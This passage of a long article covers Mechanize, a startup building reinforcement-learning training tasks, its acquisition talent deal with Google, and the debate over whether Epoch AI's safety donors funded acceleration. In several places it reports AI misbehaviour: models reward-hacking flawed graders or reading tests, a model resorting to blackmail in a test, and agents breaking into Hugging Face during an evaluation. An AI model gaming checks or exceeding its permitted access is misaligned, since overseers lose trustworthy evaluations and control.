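In one common method, the update changes the model's parameters in proportion to

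Σ (rᵢ − r̄) ∇ log p(attemptᵢ).

Here rᵢ is the reward for attempt i, and r̄ is the group's average reward. The last term is the direction in which to change the parameters to make that attempt more likely. The update therefore makes above-average attempts more likely and below-average ones less likely.

Suppose the model makes eight attempts. In six, it types the English label straight into the page, so a Spanish customer would see English, and those attempts fail. The other two use the translation files and pass. The average reward is 0.25, so each success gets a weight of +0.75 and each failure −0.25. If that choice alone decides the result, and the model previously chose correctly 25% of the time, a fairly large update might raise the figure to 29%. If the success rate in later groups also matches the model's odds of choosing correctly, 18 updates of that kind would take the figure above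 90%.

The developer wants the model to learn to look for the conventions in any codebase, so it trains the model on many tasks with different applications and different traps.

When all eight attempts succeed, or all eight fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing. If the model succeeds with probability s, the chance that a group of eight contains at least one success and one failure is

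1 − s⁸ − (1 − s)⁸.

That is 90% when s is 25%, but only 8% when s is 1% or 99%. A task is useful only while it is hard but possible, so a supplier has to keep making harder ones. Mechanize warns new engineers that their first ideas will probably be too easy, and suggests making them ten times harder.

The grader is the difficult part to build. Mechanize describes a case in which a model had to push its work to a project's main branch, the main copy of the code. The model made its own copy of the whole project and pushed the work there, but the grader checked only the original project and gave it zero. In training, a mistake like that discourages good work. A grader can also reward bad work. If the model could read the tests, for instance, it might write code that only produced the expected spreadsheet. Fixed tests are reliable but require very detailed instructions, while an AI grader is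 more flexible but may score the same work differently on different days. An engineer typically spends about a week on a task, mostly checking the grader.

A FrontierMath problem has nearly the same parts as one of these tasks, and a developer could use either to train or test a model. Mechanize says AI companies use its tasks for both. This overlap made the founders' experience of building tests useful in their new business, and it made measuring AI hard to separate from improving it.

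### From startup to Google

Mechanize's first target was software development, according to The Decoder's *Mechanize is building digital offices to train AI agents*. Dina (2026), in *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup*, explains that the company chose software because code can be graded. The product was much narrower than the launch announcement, much of which was about tasks without clear criteria for success. Some of the product's tasks do, however, require a model to consult a simulated colleague or to find faults in a new feature without being told where to look.

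By May 2026, Mechanize described its business as selling RL environments to "the leading AI labs", without naming them. It had about 35 staff, did not train models and had no plans for a consumer product. It has not published its sales or said how many tasks it has delivered. If 25 of its staff each finished one task a week, it would produce around 1,200 tasks a year.

Mechanize also published a benchmark that month. In *Introducing GBA Eval*, Yang, Erdil and Besiroglu (2026) argued that poor-quality tests and training tasks were a major barrier to better models, and that their company put quality before quantity. GBA Eval asks an AI agent to write an emulator for the Game Boy Advance, a program that lets the handheld console's games run on a computer. The grader plays back fixed sequences of button presses and compares the images with those from an established emulator. It also tests the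 sound and other functions. Epoch lists the benchmark on its website and takes the results from Mechanize's public leaderboard.

On 24 April 2026, Mechanize announced that it had raised $9.1 million at a $500 million valuation, so it sold less than 2% of the company. Distill Intelligence's *Latest Mechanize News & Updates* names three investors in the round, including Adam D'Angelo, a co-founder of the question-and-answer site Quora.

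In early August, Business Insider reported that Google was in talks with Mechanize on a deal worth more than $1.5 billion, three times the April valuation. Google would hire some of the staff and license the technology, which Mechanize could still license to others. SiliconANGLE's *Google targets AI startup Mechanize's technology and talent in proposed $1.5B deal* (2026) gives the likely reason for Google's interest, which is that people generally considered its coding agents worse than Anthropic's and OpenAI's.

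Google completed the deal by 12 September, according to Sina's *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026), which relays a Business Insider report. Besiroglu had been at Google DeepMind since August, and more than ten Mechanize engineers had moved there too. The recruits mainly work on mid-training, a stage between a model's first training on huge amounts of text and its final tuning. Sina says the financial terms are public but gives only the $1.5 billion figure from the earlier talks, so the price Google paid is unclear. Mechanize has a new chief executive and expects to continue without its founding team.

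Mechanize did not train models itself, but its best-known founder left for a developer that does. Google paid for help in making its models better at coding, which is capabilities work.

### The founders' case for automation

The founders' case starts from a bet that most of AI's value will come from automating ordinary work, not from "geniuses in a data center". The phrase echoes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had predicted a country of them. In an interview with Patel around the launch, which Zvi summarised and disputed at length, the founders said that a lack of good reasoning was not what held the economy back. An AI that designed a new battery overnight, they argued, would still need someone to run the mine, build the factory and deal with late deliveries. Zvi replied that good reasoning also helps people fix mines, factories and deliveries, and that societies would not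 spend so much on education if reasoning mattered so little.

Their second claim is that full automation is a long way off. By Zvi's account, they expected an AI that could do everything a remote worker does to arrive between 2040 and 2045. They argued that a job contains many more tasks than outsiders notice. For example, they thought AI would be able to book flights by the end of 2025, but said travel agents spend little of their time doing so. Zvi asked why the remaining tasks should be so much harder, and pointed out that employers can cut most of a team once AI does most of its work.

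The founders also based their forecast on the compute used in AI, which they said had grown by ten orders of magnitude in ten years and could grow by perhaps three more. They thought that major new abilities had come with growth in compute and would come more slowly once that growth ran out. Sevilla and his colleagues had measured a slower trend, equivalent to about six orders of magnitude in ten years. At that rate, three more would take about five years, so the slowdown would start around 2030. Zvi objected that developers were also getting much more out of each unit of compute and had found ways to improve models without more of it.

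The third claim is that delay means more deaths and less wealth, as Barnett had argued on the EA Forum. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose that getting advanced AI a year earlier prevented a tenth of one year's deaths, or 6 million. With about 8 billion people alive, the earlier arrival would be worth it on this count only if it raised the chance of AI killing everyone by less than 0.075 percentage points, or about 1 in 1,300. The one-tenth figure is invented, and the calculation leaves out the gains in wealth and the loss of future generations. But it shows why Barnett's argument will seem compelling to someone who thinks speeding up adds no risk and reckless to someone who thinks it adds even one percentage point.

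The founders' last claim is that people have little control over where technology goes. Their 2025 essay *The future of AI is already written* argues that inventions tend to appear once the conditions for them exist, often in several places at once, and that full automation will come whether or not any one group works on it. Good historical evidence supports the first point. Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace arrived at natural selection independently, and Elisha Gray filed papers for a telephone on the same day as Alexander Graham Bell.

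This claim is hard to reconcile with the one about delay. If Mechanize could not change when automation arrived, it could not save any lives by hurrying. The two claims are consistent only if automation is inevitable but can arrive sooner or later. Most of the company's critics were worried about how fast it would arrive, so the argument from inevitability does not address their concern.

### "Unfalsifiable stories of doom"

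Seven months after the launch, the founders published *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025), a reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AI trained with current methods will develop strange goals of its own and, once it is powerful enough, will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing them. The founders chose the book because they could find no other text as close to a standard case for doom.

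The founders' main complaint is that the book relies on parables and offers almost no evidence from real AI systems. They found six examples in its online supplement, including an AI model that resorted to blackmail in a test, one that cheated on coding tasks and one that called itself "MechaHitler". They argue that these are human vices and so are poor evidence of alien motives. They add that millions of people use AI models every day and rarely if ever catch one plotting mass murder. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a model trained to seem friendly will seem friendly whatever its goals are. The founders say the same reasoning would imply that a colleague who brings in home-made cookies might be planning to poison the office, and that nobody should believe in such a plot without specific evidence.

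They also rejected the book's comparison with evolution, which selected people for having children but produced people who enjoy ice cream and use contraception. Evolution can change only the genome, which contains nothing a person learns in life, while gradient descent, the procedure that trains AI models, directly adjusts every connection in the network. The founders thought this was more like raising a child, and that children who are taught that something is immoral usually come to believe it.

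Finally, they denied that people will get only one chance to make powerful AI safe. They used Microsoft as an example of something between powerless and all-powerful, since nobody could easily shut it down but it could not take over the world. They argued that AI will pass through the same middle range, and that developers can find and fix problems there, as they did between GPT-1 and GPT-5.

The essay got a mixed reception on the EA Forum. One commenter wrote that demanding experimental evidence misses the point when an argument predicts that the danger will appear only in more capable models. The commenter reasoned that if a person can think of a way for an AI to deceive its trainers, a more capable AI might think of it too. Another called the dispute over alien preferences a red herring, because a single human who became superintelligent would also be dangerous. A third, who had encouraged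 reposting the essay on the Forum, defended it by saying that many people there accept Yudkowsky and Soares's argument.

The red herring point is good. The founders' best argument is that models behave more like flawed people than like aliens, but that is reassuring only if flawed people could be trusted with far more power than anyone has had. They partly anticipated this objection, noting that Yudkowsky and Soares themselves favour making humans more intelligent and asking why AIs with similar morals would be worse.

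The comparison with a child's upbringing is also weaker for reinforcement learning, the kind of training Mechanize makes tasks for. In the invoice example, the update strengthens whatever behavior earned the reward. If the grader has a flaw, the model learns to exploit it, and the developer ends up rewarding behavior it didn't want. The founders accepted that this problem, known as reward hacking, was among the most plausible future risks from AI. It occurred on a large scale in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. METR, the evaluation group formerly called ARC Evals, investigated and thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored.

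That incident partly supports the founders. The agents showed a fault that earlier models had shown, they did not try to kill anyone, and OpenAI had a chance to respond. But it also shows how much finding and fixing faults depends on having time. If models become twice as capable in six months instead of twelve, developers have half as long to find each new fault before the next models arrive. The founders' argument for safety assumes gradual progress, but their company was trying to make progress faster.

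### Does automating work lead to dangerous AI?

Most people who criticised the launch on Twitter had formed their views independently of Yudkowsky and Soares. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, respected the founders' work at Epoch but thought automating most labour would be a huge loss for most people and contribute directly to runaway growth in AI's intelligence. He saw Mechanize as another company racing to build AI that can do anything a person can.

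One of the two objections raised by Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, was that the founders had no plan for gradual disempowerment, in which people could lose influence over companies and governments that no longer need their work. This could happen without any AI turning on its makers. A government that depends on taxpayers and soldiers has reasons to listen to them, and it would have fewer if machines supplied both the revenue and the army. Besiroglu's remark about dividends and welfare assumes that people without jobs would keep enough political power to go on receiving them.

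Kulveit's other objection was economic. Mechanize wanted to teach models to carry out long tasks, work with others and recover from setbacks. He thought these skills complement raw intelligence instead of replacing it, so improving them would make it more profitable to build more intelligent models. As a rough illustration, suppose the value of an AI worker is its intelligence multiplied by its reliability. Raising intelligence from 10 to 11 then adds 1 unit of value if reliability is 1, but 3 units if reliability is 3. A company that improved only reliability would therefore still increase the reward for making models more intelligent.

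Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, partly defended the launch. He supported automating labour but opposed an arms race towards the riskiest kinds of AI. He wanted a stronger push towards specialised AI and away from general superintelligence, which he thought was likely to be very dangerous, and he considered automating particular kinds of work a step in the right direction.

Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, replied that he had rarely heard a company pitch a less specialised product, since skills such as setting new priorities when something goes wrong are useful for nearly any goal. He also expected autonomy to be the last part of general AI to arrive, so work on it would remove the main remaining obstacle. In December 2024, he had warned that people who built tests for dangerous abilities were doing much the same things as someone who wanted to speed those abilities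 up, because tests focus developers' attention.

Ngo was right about the pitch. The product Mechanize went on to sell doesn't fully match either view. Its tasks are mostly in one profession, as Ó hÉigeartaigh would have wanted, but that profession is software engineering, which makes up a large part of AI research. Of all the kinds of office work Mechanize could have started with, this was the most likely to speed up AI development. A model that learned to rewrite a large codebase would help build the next model much more than one that learned to run a hotel's front desk.

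Zvi thought the disagreement depended mainly on how soon superintelligence would arrive. If it is 20 years away, he argued, better AI for ordinary work mostly improves life in the meantime, but if it is close, developing that AI leaves less time to prepare. He found the founders' decision understandable given their beliefs, but thought most of those beliefs were wrong. He no longer worried that companies like Mechanize would draw more money into AI, and cared more about which abilities they were developing.

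### The founders' forecasts against the evidence of 2026

The founders' forecast for 2040 to 2045 cannot be checked in 2026, but they also made shorter-term claims. They told Patel that AI would probably learn to act as an agent within three to five years, or between 2028 and 2030. Mechanize's own account of its work suggests that this forecast was too cautious for software. Its engineers write little code because "humans writing code is too slow". They direct AI agents, which write features and tests and study the records of other agents' attempts. The company still needs people to choose the tasks and check the graders, but it has already begun to automate parts of that work.

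They thought superintelligence was far away mainly because of their view of AI research. They said that progress had come mostly from compute, and that AI lacked many of the skills research requires. A model could solve a new mathematical problem but was much worse at deciding which problems were worth solving. Besiroglu also cited diminishing returns, the tendency for each improvement to take more effort than the last.

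In November 2026 METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, based partly on Anthropic's internal data. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI's help with the research. This is strong evidence against the claim that automating AI research would not matter much. If compute were the real limit, AI's help should have made little difference to the pace.

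The other part of their view, that AI cannot tell which research directions are promising, has held up only a little better. In *TasteVal* (2026), Jaffe and Sherburn had Claude Opus 5.5 plan experiments for eight open-ended AI research tasks while a fixed coding agent ran them. It used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best of 24 experts on each task. But people had chosen the tasks, so the model showed good judgement about how to pursue a question, not about which question to ask. The same is true of GPT-6 Astra's work on FrontierMath Erdős, where Erdős had posed the conjectures and Bloom had picked them.

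In April 2025 the founders expected 15 to 20 more years of progress before AI could do everything a remote worker does. By the end of 2026 about 13 to 18 of those years would remain. If the whole field then moved at twice the old pace, it would get there between 2033 and 2036. This rough calculation assumes that the founders were right about how much progress was needed, and that a finding about one company's models and well-specified tasks applies to everything a remote worker does. AI may improve more slowly at work without clear criteria for success, but the pace may also keep rising as better models do more of the research.

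An earlier date strengthens Zvi's objection, because the founders' case for speed was easier to defend when the most dangerous systems seemed two decades away. It also makes the founders' work more important, since they had been selling AI companies training tasks in the profession that now seems to be speeding AI up.

### How much difference did Mechanize make?

Mechanize sold environments to companies that were already racing to improve AI agents, so its counterfactual effect depends on how easily they could have got the same thing elsewhere. With 35 staff, it looks easy to replace next to the many other suppliers operating by 2026. Palazzolo, in *‘Reinforcement Learning Gym’ Startup, Buoyed by Labs’ Appetite For Training Data*, reported that AI developers were paying startups to build copies of applications such as Salesforce and Excel, and that one such startup, Fleet, had reached a valuation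 of $750 million. Deeptune raised $43 million in March for its "training gyms", and Mercor bought it four months later. Mercor has a network of more than 5 million experts who write tasks and graders, and was in early talks to raise money at a valuation of about $20 billion, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

AI developers can also build environments themselves. They have many engineers, large codebases, and the strongest coding agents, often including some they have not released. Agents now do much of the work of making a task, so a developer with better agents should find it easier each year to do without a supplier.

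One reason to think Mechanize mattered more than its size suggests is its founders' claim about quality. If most environments on the market have bad graders, a supplier with good ones is hard to replace, and more tasks from its rivals won't make up for losing it. The founders had an obvious interest in saying so, but the better their product was, the weaker their defence that somebody else would have done the same.

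The other reason is the $1.5 billion price Google discussed, since companies seldom consider paying that much for something they could easily get elsewhere. But the price is a poor measure of acceleration. Google was behind Anthropic and OpenAI in coding, and catching up could be worth billions to it even if the best models improved no faster. The price may also include a premium for keeping Besiroglu and his colleagues from working for a competitor. A stronger Google might still pressure the leaders to move faster, but nobody has measured that effect.

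The best evidence would come from a Mechanize customer that trained two copies of a model with the same compute, one with Mechanize's tasks and one with other suppliers' tasks in their place, and compared them on software work that neither had seen. If the first copy scored 2 points higher, and the developer's models normally gained 4 points a month, Mechanize's tasks would be worth about two weeks of progress to that developer. The lasting effect would be smaller if the developer's engineers could have made equally good tasks themselves after a short delay, and larger if the better model also sped up the developer's research. The comparison should therefore include AI research tasks as well as ordinary software.

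AI developers probably run comparisons like this already, because they need to know which suppliers are worth paying, but none has published one for Mechanize. Until one does, the number of competitors suggests that the company brought advanced AI forward by days or weeks, probably not months. Google hired Besiroglu and more than ten of his engineers, so their effect now depends on how much better they are than the people Google would otherwise have assigned to the work.

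## The dispute over whether safety donations had paid for acceleration, 2025

After Mechanize launched, people argued about whether automating all work was wise and whether the company's founders had betrayed those who paid for their earlier research. Dyos reported that Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, told Besiroglu on Twitter, "You are a traitor." Another user thought the launch nearly confirmed that Epoch's research had been feeding into work on the most advanced models.

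The general charge is capability drift, in which work funded to understand AI or make it safer ends up accelerating it. Many critics thought this had happened before. One LessWrong user wrote that the founders of DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence had all started out in the name of safety but had greatly increased the danger.

Critics said that Epoch had presented itself as a safety organisation, that donations meant for safety had paid for acceleration, that Mechanize's founders were exploiting work done at Epoch, and that Epoch had endorsed the company. The evidence is different for each accusation.

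### Was Epoch a safety organisation?

Many people thought Epoch was a safety organisation. The EA Forum user who posted news of the launch called it "a safety-focused AI org", and Zvi called it an AI safety organisation too. They had reasons to think so, since Epoch's money came mostly from a budget for AI risk, it had appealed for more funding on the Forum in 2023, and it was still advertising jobs there in December 2024. One commenter thought readers could fairly infer some shared purpose from such posts because Epoch had added no disclaimer.

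Epoch had never promised to make AI safer, though. In January 2025, three months before the launch, a LessWrong user asked how Epoch was improving the world, given that its funders worried about AI risk and much of its work seemed useful to AI developers. Epoch's director, Sevilla, replied that management had chosen not to talk publicly about risk because the managers disagreed about it, thought the subject would put off sceptical stakeholders, and found the evidence too weak to write about comfortably. Some stakeholders had told him they hoped Epoch would gain influence first and speak up about risk later, but he was not comfortable with that plan and told readers not to expect it.

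This is strong evidence that Epoch wasn't posing as a safety organisation, and it also helps explain why so many people misunderstood. If Epoch kept quiet about risk to avoid alienating sceptics, it also did little to correct worried donors who assumed it was on their side. After the launch, a LessWrong critic who had believed that Epoch existed to reduce the risk of catastrophe admitted that Epoch had explicitly said otherwise, and that the critic had learned this only that week.

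Epoch AI explained its position much more plainly in June 2025, when Sevilla wrote that it would continue doing projects that advance or slow down AI, as long as their main purpose was public understanding. The clarification was useful, but people who donated in 2023 did not have it when they decided to give.

The founders of Mechanize had been more open about their opinions. Tao Lin, who had talked with all three over several years, said they discussed AI safety in good faith but never seemed opposed to acceleration or especially in favour of safety. "I don't feel betrayed, we were allies in one context, but no longer," he wrote. A Forum user who listened to three podcasts featuring the founders had a similar impression, and thought that by the end of one, a debate between Barnett and Erdil, the two had come close to openly mocking the usual arguments about AI risk. The founders' scepticism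 therefore predated the company, which makes it hard to dismiss as an excuse they invented once there was money to be made.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, disagreed with Lin. He thought "they clearly communicated safety priorities online", and quoted Sevilla's January statement that he took AI risks seriously and thought them worth preparing for. The quotation is accurate but doesn't support the point well, because Sevilla was not one of Mechanize's founders and added in the same comment that he had grown more sceptical about the risks and would favour slightly faster development.

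### What the donors had paid for

The most detailed exchange about the money took place on the EA Forum, where Barnett complained that a prominent member of the movement had called him a "sellout and traitor" merely for starting a company. A critic answered that the accusation was instead about Barnett taking AI safety money from people who wanted to slow AI down and allegedly using the results to speed it up. Chris Leong, who also opposed Mechanize, objected that it wasn't clear Open Philanthropy wanted to slow AI down. The critic then described the funders instead as people who wanted to study capability trends to learn how to make AI safer.

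Barnett denied the charge at every step:

- He had never taken money earmarked for slowing AI and used it to accelerate AI.
- Mechanize was a new company with its own funding, and none of the donations that had supported him was behind it.
- The company did not plan to make meaningful use of benchmarks, datasets or tools from his earlier jobs.
- He had no lasting duty to act on the views of people who had once funded his employer. People change jobs and change their minds, and he thought an indefinite obligation had no basis in law or ordinary morals.
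- Even if there were such a duty, the grant that paid him had, as far as he knew, never mentioned slowing AI.

The published grant records support his last point. Good Ventures, for example, gives the purpose of one grant as "to support research on the trajectory and impact of AI". In January, Sevilla had said he thought Open Philanthropy mainly wanted evidence to use in its own staff's models of AI, but also evidence for policymakers on questions such as whether AI could rapidly improve its own software. Two senior people at Open Philanthropy had singled out Epoch's paper on algorithmic progress for praise because it fed directly into their models. Epoch had complete editorial control and had turned down topics that Open Philanthropy's staff suggested.

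On this account, the main donor got the research it paid for, and people who expected AI to be dangerous also used that research. Sevilla disagreed with *AI 2027* and *Situational Awareness*, two widely read forecasts of very rapid AI progress, but pointed out that both relied heavily on Epoch's work.

Open Philanthropy does not seem to have felt cheated. According to Epoch AI's *Funders*, it gave another $8.5 million in April 2025, the month Mechanize launched. That is weak evidence, because it may have decided on the grant before hearing of Mechanize. But in October 2026 it gave $22.7 million more, its largest grant to Epoch so far. This support would not reassure someone who thinks Epoch's work makes a catastrophe more likely, since a satisfied donor can still be mistaken.

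The donors probably did pay for some acceleration through Epoch's own research. In his January comment, written before Mechanize existed, Epoch's director, Sevilla, said the organisation was willing to publish work that would "plausibly speed up AI development" if it served the mission. His examples were FrontierMath and a paper on distributed training, which means training one model on hardware spread over many places. OpenAI had paid for most of FrontierMath, but donors covered much of Epoch's other work. Nobody has measured how much Epoch's research affected the pace of AI development.

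Investors paid for Mechanize's own contribution to acceleration. Safety donations are likely to have supported it only through Epoch salaries, if at all. Besiroglu and Erdil had not yet left Epoch when the company launched, so some of the planning must have happened while Epoch employed them, though perhaps in their free time. The founders may not have originally intended to start a company. An admirer of Marcus Abramovitch, one of the investors, wrote after talking to him that Abramovitch's main influence had been to convince the three founders that a nonprofit was the wrong structure for their plans.

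The sums involved were probably small. In 2023, Epoch budgeted $3.42 million for the year to September 2025. Even if that had covered only the 13 people Epoch employed when it drew up the budget, two employees would have cost about $44,000 a month, and they presumably did some work for Epoch in their last month.

One LessWrong user went further, writing that the founders had basically taken Open Philanthropy's money to develop a startup idea. When asked for a source, the user eventually found a tweet saying that the founders had worked on closely related things at Epoch, but conceded that it would be a little too strong to say they had definitely built Mechanize while employed there. The user also found research from the founders' time at Epoch on the economic effects of automation, which is the kind of work Epoch was supposed to do, but nothing showing that they had worked directly on automating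 jobs. The user agreed to edit the claim to avoid implying that Open Philanthropy had knowingly funded Mechanize.

### What former employees owe

Barnett argued against a permanent duty to past funders, but a Forum commenter pointed out that his critics' argument required only a temporary one. The commenter imagined a new lawyer who spends several years at an environmental group, gaining skill and a reputation at its expense, then uses them to get a lucrative job at a timber company. Most people would think that shady. Governments also temporarily restrict the jobs some officials can take after leaving, partly because even appearing to cash in on public service does harm. The commenter would probably still have cleared Barnett, but didn't want others to conclude that no such duty ever exists.

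This is a better argument than the one Barnett answered. Its weakness is that the lawyer leaves a group that takes a side and joins the other side, while Epoch was closer to a statistics office. If a government statistician leaves to work for a hedge fund, people may reasonably ask whether the fund is getting unpublished figures, but few would call the statistician a traitor to the public. The comparison with the lawyer works only if one already believes Epoch belonged to the safety movement.

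Leong's complaint was about trust. He argued that forecasting organisations need staff who disagree about AI risk, since like-minded people will share biases, and need outsiders to share information with them freely. Hiring such staff and getting such information both become harder, he said, if staff who are less worried about the risks leave and use what they have learned to profit from the AI boom. He also expected funders to become warier of hiring sceptics, and of organisations like Epoch in general. He called this "a major burning of the commons".

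An Epoch employee replied that Leong's attitude would lead to an intellectual bubble. The employee wrote that people will use what they learn as they think best, and that it would be bad for the safety community to rely only on forecasts from committed safety advocates. Leong answered that he was talking about whom to fund, not telling anyone to ignore good forecasts by people with other views.

Another commenter asked what the founders had misused. A doctor must keep a patient's records private, and people know roughly what that rule covers. A rule against ever using what you learn from people in ways they would dislike is far broader, and would also condemn former OpenAI employees who left over safety and then used their experience to criticise the company. Leong replied that, in his view, the misuse was "recklessly accelerating AI".

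Given that answer, the charge of misuse depends on the older disagreement about whether faster AI is harmful. Someone who thinks it isn't will see three people who changed jobs. But Leong's prediction about trust does not depend on who is right. A funder who worries about acceleration has good reason to be more careful after Mechanize, even if nobody broke a promise, and an organisation that wants to employ sceptics will have to reassure that funder.

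Leong would have had a much stronger case if Mechanize had used information given to Epoch in confidence, but nobody has come forward with an example.

### What the founders took with them

Habryka asked whether Mechanize would have to pay Epoch to use its benchmarks. The question mattered because if a nonprofit gave its benchmarks free to a company led by its own associate director, its donors would in effect be subsidising the company's investors.

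Epoch AI gave only a general answer in June. Sevilla wrote that when staff want to make money from work they did at Epoch, "we might negotiate deals with them at a fair price". He did not say whether Mechanize had wanted or got such a deal. Epoch doesn't list Mechanize among its clients and partners, but it may leave out anything under $30,000 and might not count the sale of a benchmark as a collaboration.

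FrontierMath is unlikely to have helped Mechanize much. Under the contract, Epoch could not share OpenAI's problems without OpenAI's written permission, and mathematics problems with numerical answers would have been little help in building simulated offices. Epoch's other projects were closer to Mechanize's business. Epoch had piloted benchmarks for software engineering and remote work, and in 2025 it worked on a software engineering benchmark for METR. Mechanize announced that it would make "virtual work environments, benchmarks, and training data", and it began with software. Aschenbrenner's grant through Manifund also paid for a benchmark pilot whose subject Epoch kept confidential, though no public evidence connects that pilot with Mechanize.

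The two organisations' work clearly overlapped in subject, but nobody has shown that any task, dataset or tool moved from one to the other. Barnett denied it, with qualifications. Leong pointed out that a plan not to make "meaningful" use of earlier work could cover many things, and said he didn't know exactly what Barnett was denying. Barnett thought this unfair. In his view, nobody had produced any evidence and he had clearly said no, yet people were still questioning him as though the accusation might be true. He had called that pattern "cult-like", and later conceded that the phrase had probably made things worse. Leong replied that the community had been too trusting of OpenAI and of Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency billionaire who turned out to be a fraudster.

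Both had a point. An accuser should have some evidence, but outsiders had no way to get any because only Epoch and Mechanize knew what the founders had kept. The two organisations could have settled the question by saying publicly what, if anything, Mechanize was entitled to use.

Barnett's original critic eventually made a milder claim, that Barnett had surely used his knowledge of AI trends when deciding that a company would be profitable. He almost certainly had, but Epoch had published those trends for anyone to read, including investors and rival founders, so they gave him little private advantage.

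Ngo's complaint would hold even if nobody had transferred any files. In posts that Zvi collected, Ngo wrote that the AI safety community is good at finding the levers that control AI's development, such as tests for worrying abilities, and that people then rush to pull them. Usually someone other than the finders pulls them, but this time the finders did it themselves. He found it "particularly jarring" that people who had built evaluations as a public good were now using that work to accelerate AI. He argued that the most valuable thing a person can do in AI is often very close to the most harmful one. He didn't believe any rule could reliably separate the two, so he concluded that people should work on such powerful levers only as far as their motives are sound.

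Besiroglu then talked to Ngo and disputed that the founders had ever belonged to the safety community. Ngo still thought his complaint was accurate, because the founders had benefited from engaging with the community, but said they were a less central example than he had first believed.

The revised complaint is fair. Epoch's published work remained available after the founders left, but they took with them skill, contacts and a reputation for building hard tests, which must have helped them with investors and customers. Donors and OpenAI had each paid for part of that. But benefiting from a community's support is much less serious than deceiving it, and nearly everyone who has held a good job could be accused of benefiting in the same way.

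### Did Epoch endorse Mechanize?

Epoch shared the launch announcement on Twitter and wished the departing founders luck. The Forum user who posted the news thought this felt like "a tacit endorsement". But it would be odd for an organisation to say nothing when a co-founder leaves, and it can offer the usual good wishes without committing itself to automating the economy.

The launch also seems to have been unwelcome at Epoch. Arab Times' *AI expert starts new company to replace all human workers with AI* quotes a director at Epoch as joking, "Yay just what I wanted for my bday: a comms crisis." In June Sevilla wrote that Epoch was not a company incubator, and compared Besiroglu's departure with Hobbhahn's, who had left to start a safety organisation. He said Epoch worked with people while their paths matched its mission and parted with them when they no longer did. He also wrote that Besiroglu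 and three others had left to create Mechanize, one more person than the company's three named founders.

Epoch was publicly friendly towards Mechanize, but there is no evidence that it adopted the company's aim or gave it money. The critics' suspicion was still understandable, because Epoch's director turned out to share some of the founders' beliefs.

### Jaime Sevilla's position

Sevilla set out his opinions several times in the first half of 2025, and critics sometimes quoted one statement without the others.

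| Date in 2025 | Where | What he wrote |
|---|---|---|
| January | LessWrong | He took AI risks seriously, had become more sceptical over two years, and favoured slightly faster development, but felt "very nervous" about that view |
| April | Twitter | He saw a 15% chance that AI would end up bad for humans on balance, and supported faster development |
| April | EA Forum | His views were not Epoch's, and he was staying as its director |
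| June | Epoch's website | Epoch was neutral on whether advancing AI would benefit society |

His opinions changed less between January and April than the quarrel suggested. In January he already worried more about a few people controlling AI, and about how ordinary humans would keep their wealth in the long run, than about AI violently taking over. He said he had become more sceptical because of society's reaction to AI, his part in several evaluations of its risks, and progress that had been more gradual than he had expected ten years earlier. By April he sounded more confident that faster was better. He also said that he opposed export controls and expected almost everything in society to be automated by about 2045.

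His remarks about his family caused the most anger. "I selfishly care about me, my friends and family benefitting from AI," he wrote on Twitter, adding that whether explosive growth came in 10 years or 20 might matter a great deal to his older relatives. He said he would not endanger his family and the current generation to slightly reduce the chance of AI going extremely badly in the long term, and that it was not his place to make such a decision for everyone.

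On the Forum, one user took this as an admission that Sevilla supported Mechanize for selfish reasons. The user had mistakenly thought Sevilla was joining the company, and withdrew the comment. Sevilla replied that despite chances to join major AI companies, he had stayed at Epoch because he thought its work did more good. He was frustrated that people expected him to pretend he didn't care most about those closest to him.

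Some readers objected that effective altruism asks people to give everyone's welfare equal weight. Jeff Kaufman, another Forum user, answered that hardly anyone in the movement thinks this forbids loving your own family more. A better objection was that some jobs require impartiality. A politician may favour her mother at home but not when voting on a law, and someone whose work affects how fast AI arrives may have a similar duty. But Sevilla's relatives would benefit from faster AI only along with everybody else their age, so he was really giving more weight to people alive now than to people not yet born. Many people do that, including some effective altruists, though it matters a lot when the risk is human extinction.

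Sevilla gave a more extreme example. He said he would not wait 100 years to cut the chance of a bad outcome from 15% to 1%, because nearly everyone he knew would be dead before the benefits came. He would seriously consider waiting if the risk fell a hundredfold, but he didn't think anyone faced such a choice.

His refusal is easy to understand for a 100-year delay, but the calculation is different for the ten years he mentioned when discussing his relatives. Suppose again that advanced AI could prevent a tenth of all deaths. A ten-year delay would then mean about 60 million preventable deaths, or 0.75% of the people now alive. Someone who cared only about people alive today should still accept the delay if it lowered the chance of AI killing everyone by more than 0.75 percentage points. Even if AI could prevent every death, the threshold would be only 7.5 points. Sevilla's 15% covered all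 kinds of bad outcome, and he thought a violent takeover unlikely, so he could consistently reject the delay. He and his critics seem to have disagreed mostly about how likely AI is to kill people and whether waiting would help, rather than about how much they cared about their relatives.

Neel Nanda, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, believed that Sevilla was sincerely motivated in part by reducing the risk of catastrophe, and that he disagreed with others mostly about the facts. Nanda was much less sure that Mechanize's founders cared about the risk. Another LessWrong user thought the risk could hardly be influencing Sevilla's decisions, because he had said so plainly what he would not give up for safety. Someone else replied that a person can care about two things and still refuse to trade a lot of one for a little of the other.

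Sevilla insisted that his opinions were not Epoch's. In January he wrote that his staff ranged from very worried to sceptical and that nobody dismissed the risks, although the sceptics tended to be more outspoken. He also wrote that he rejected suggestions from Open Philanthropy's staff when they did not fit his vision of what Epoch should write about. The distinction between his views and Epoch's is real but incomplete, because even without altering any figures, a director who chooses the topics has some influence over whether an organisation studies the dangers of AI or its economic promise.

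The LessWrong critic who had misjudged Epoch's purpose felt bad about picking on it, because Sevilla was being unusually honest and was suffering for it. The critic guessed, without data, that for every organisation as open as Epoch, at least three others were only pretending to care about catastrophic risk. But other directors would certainly have learned from the reaction to Sevilla's candour to keep such thoughts to themselves, leaving donors less informed.

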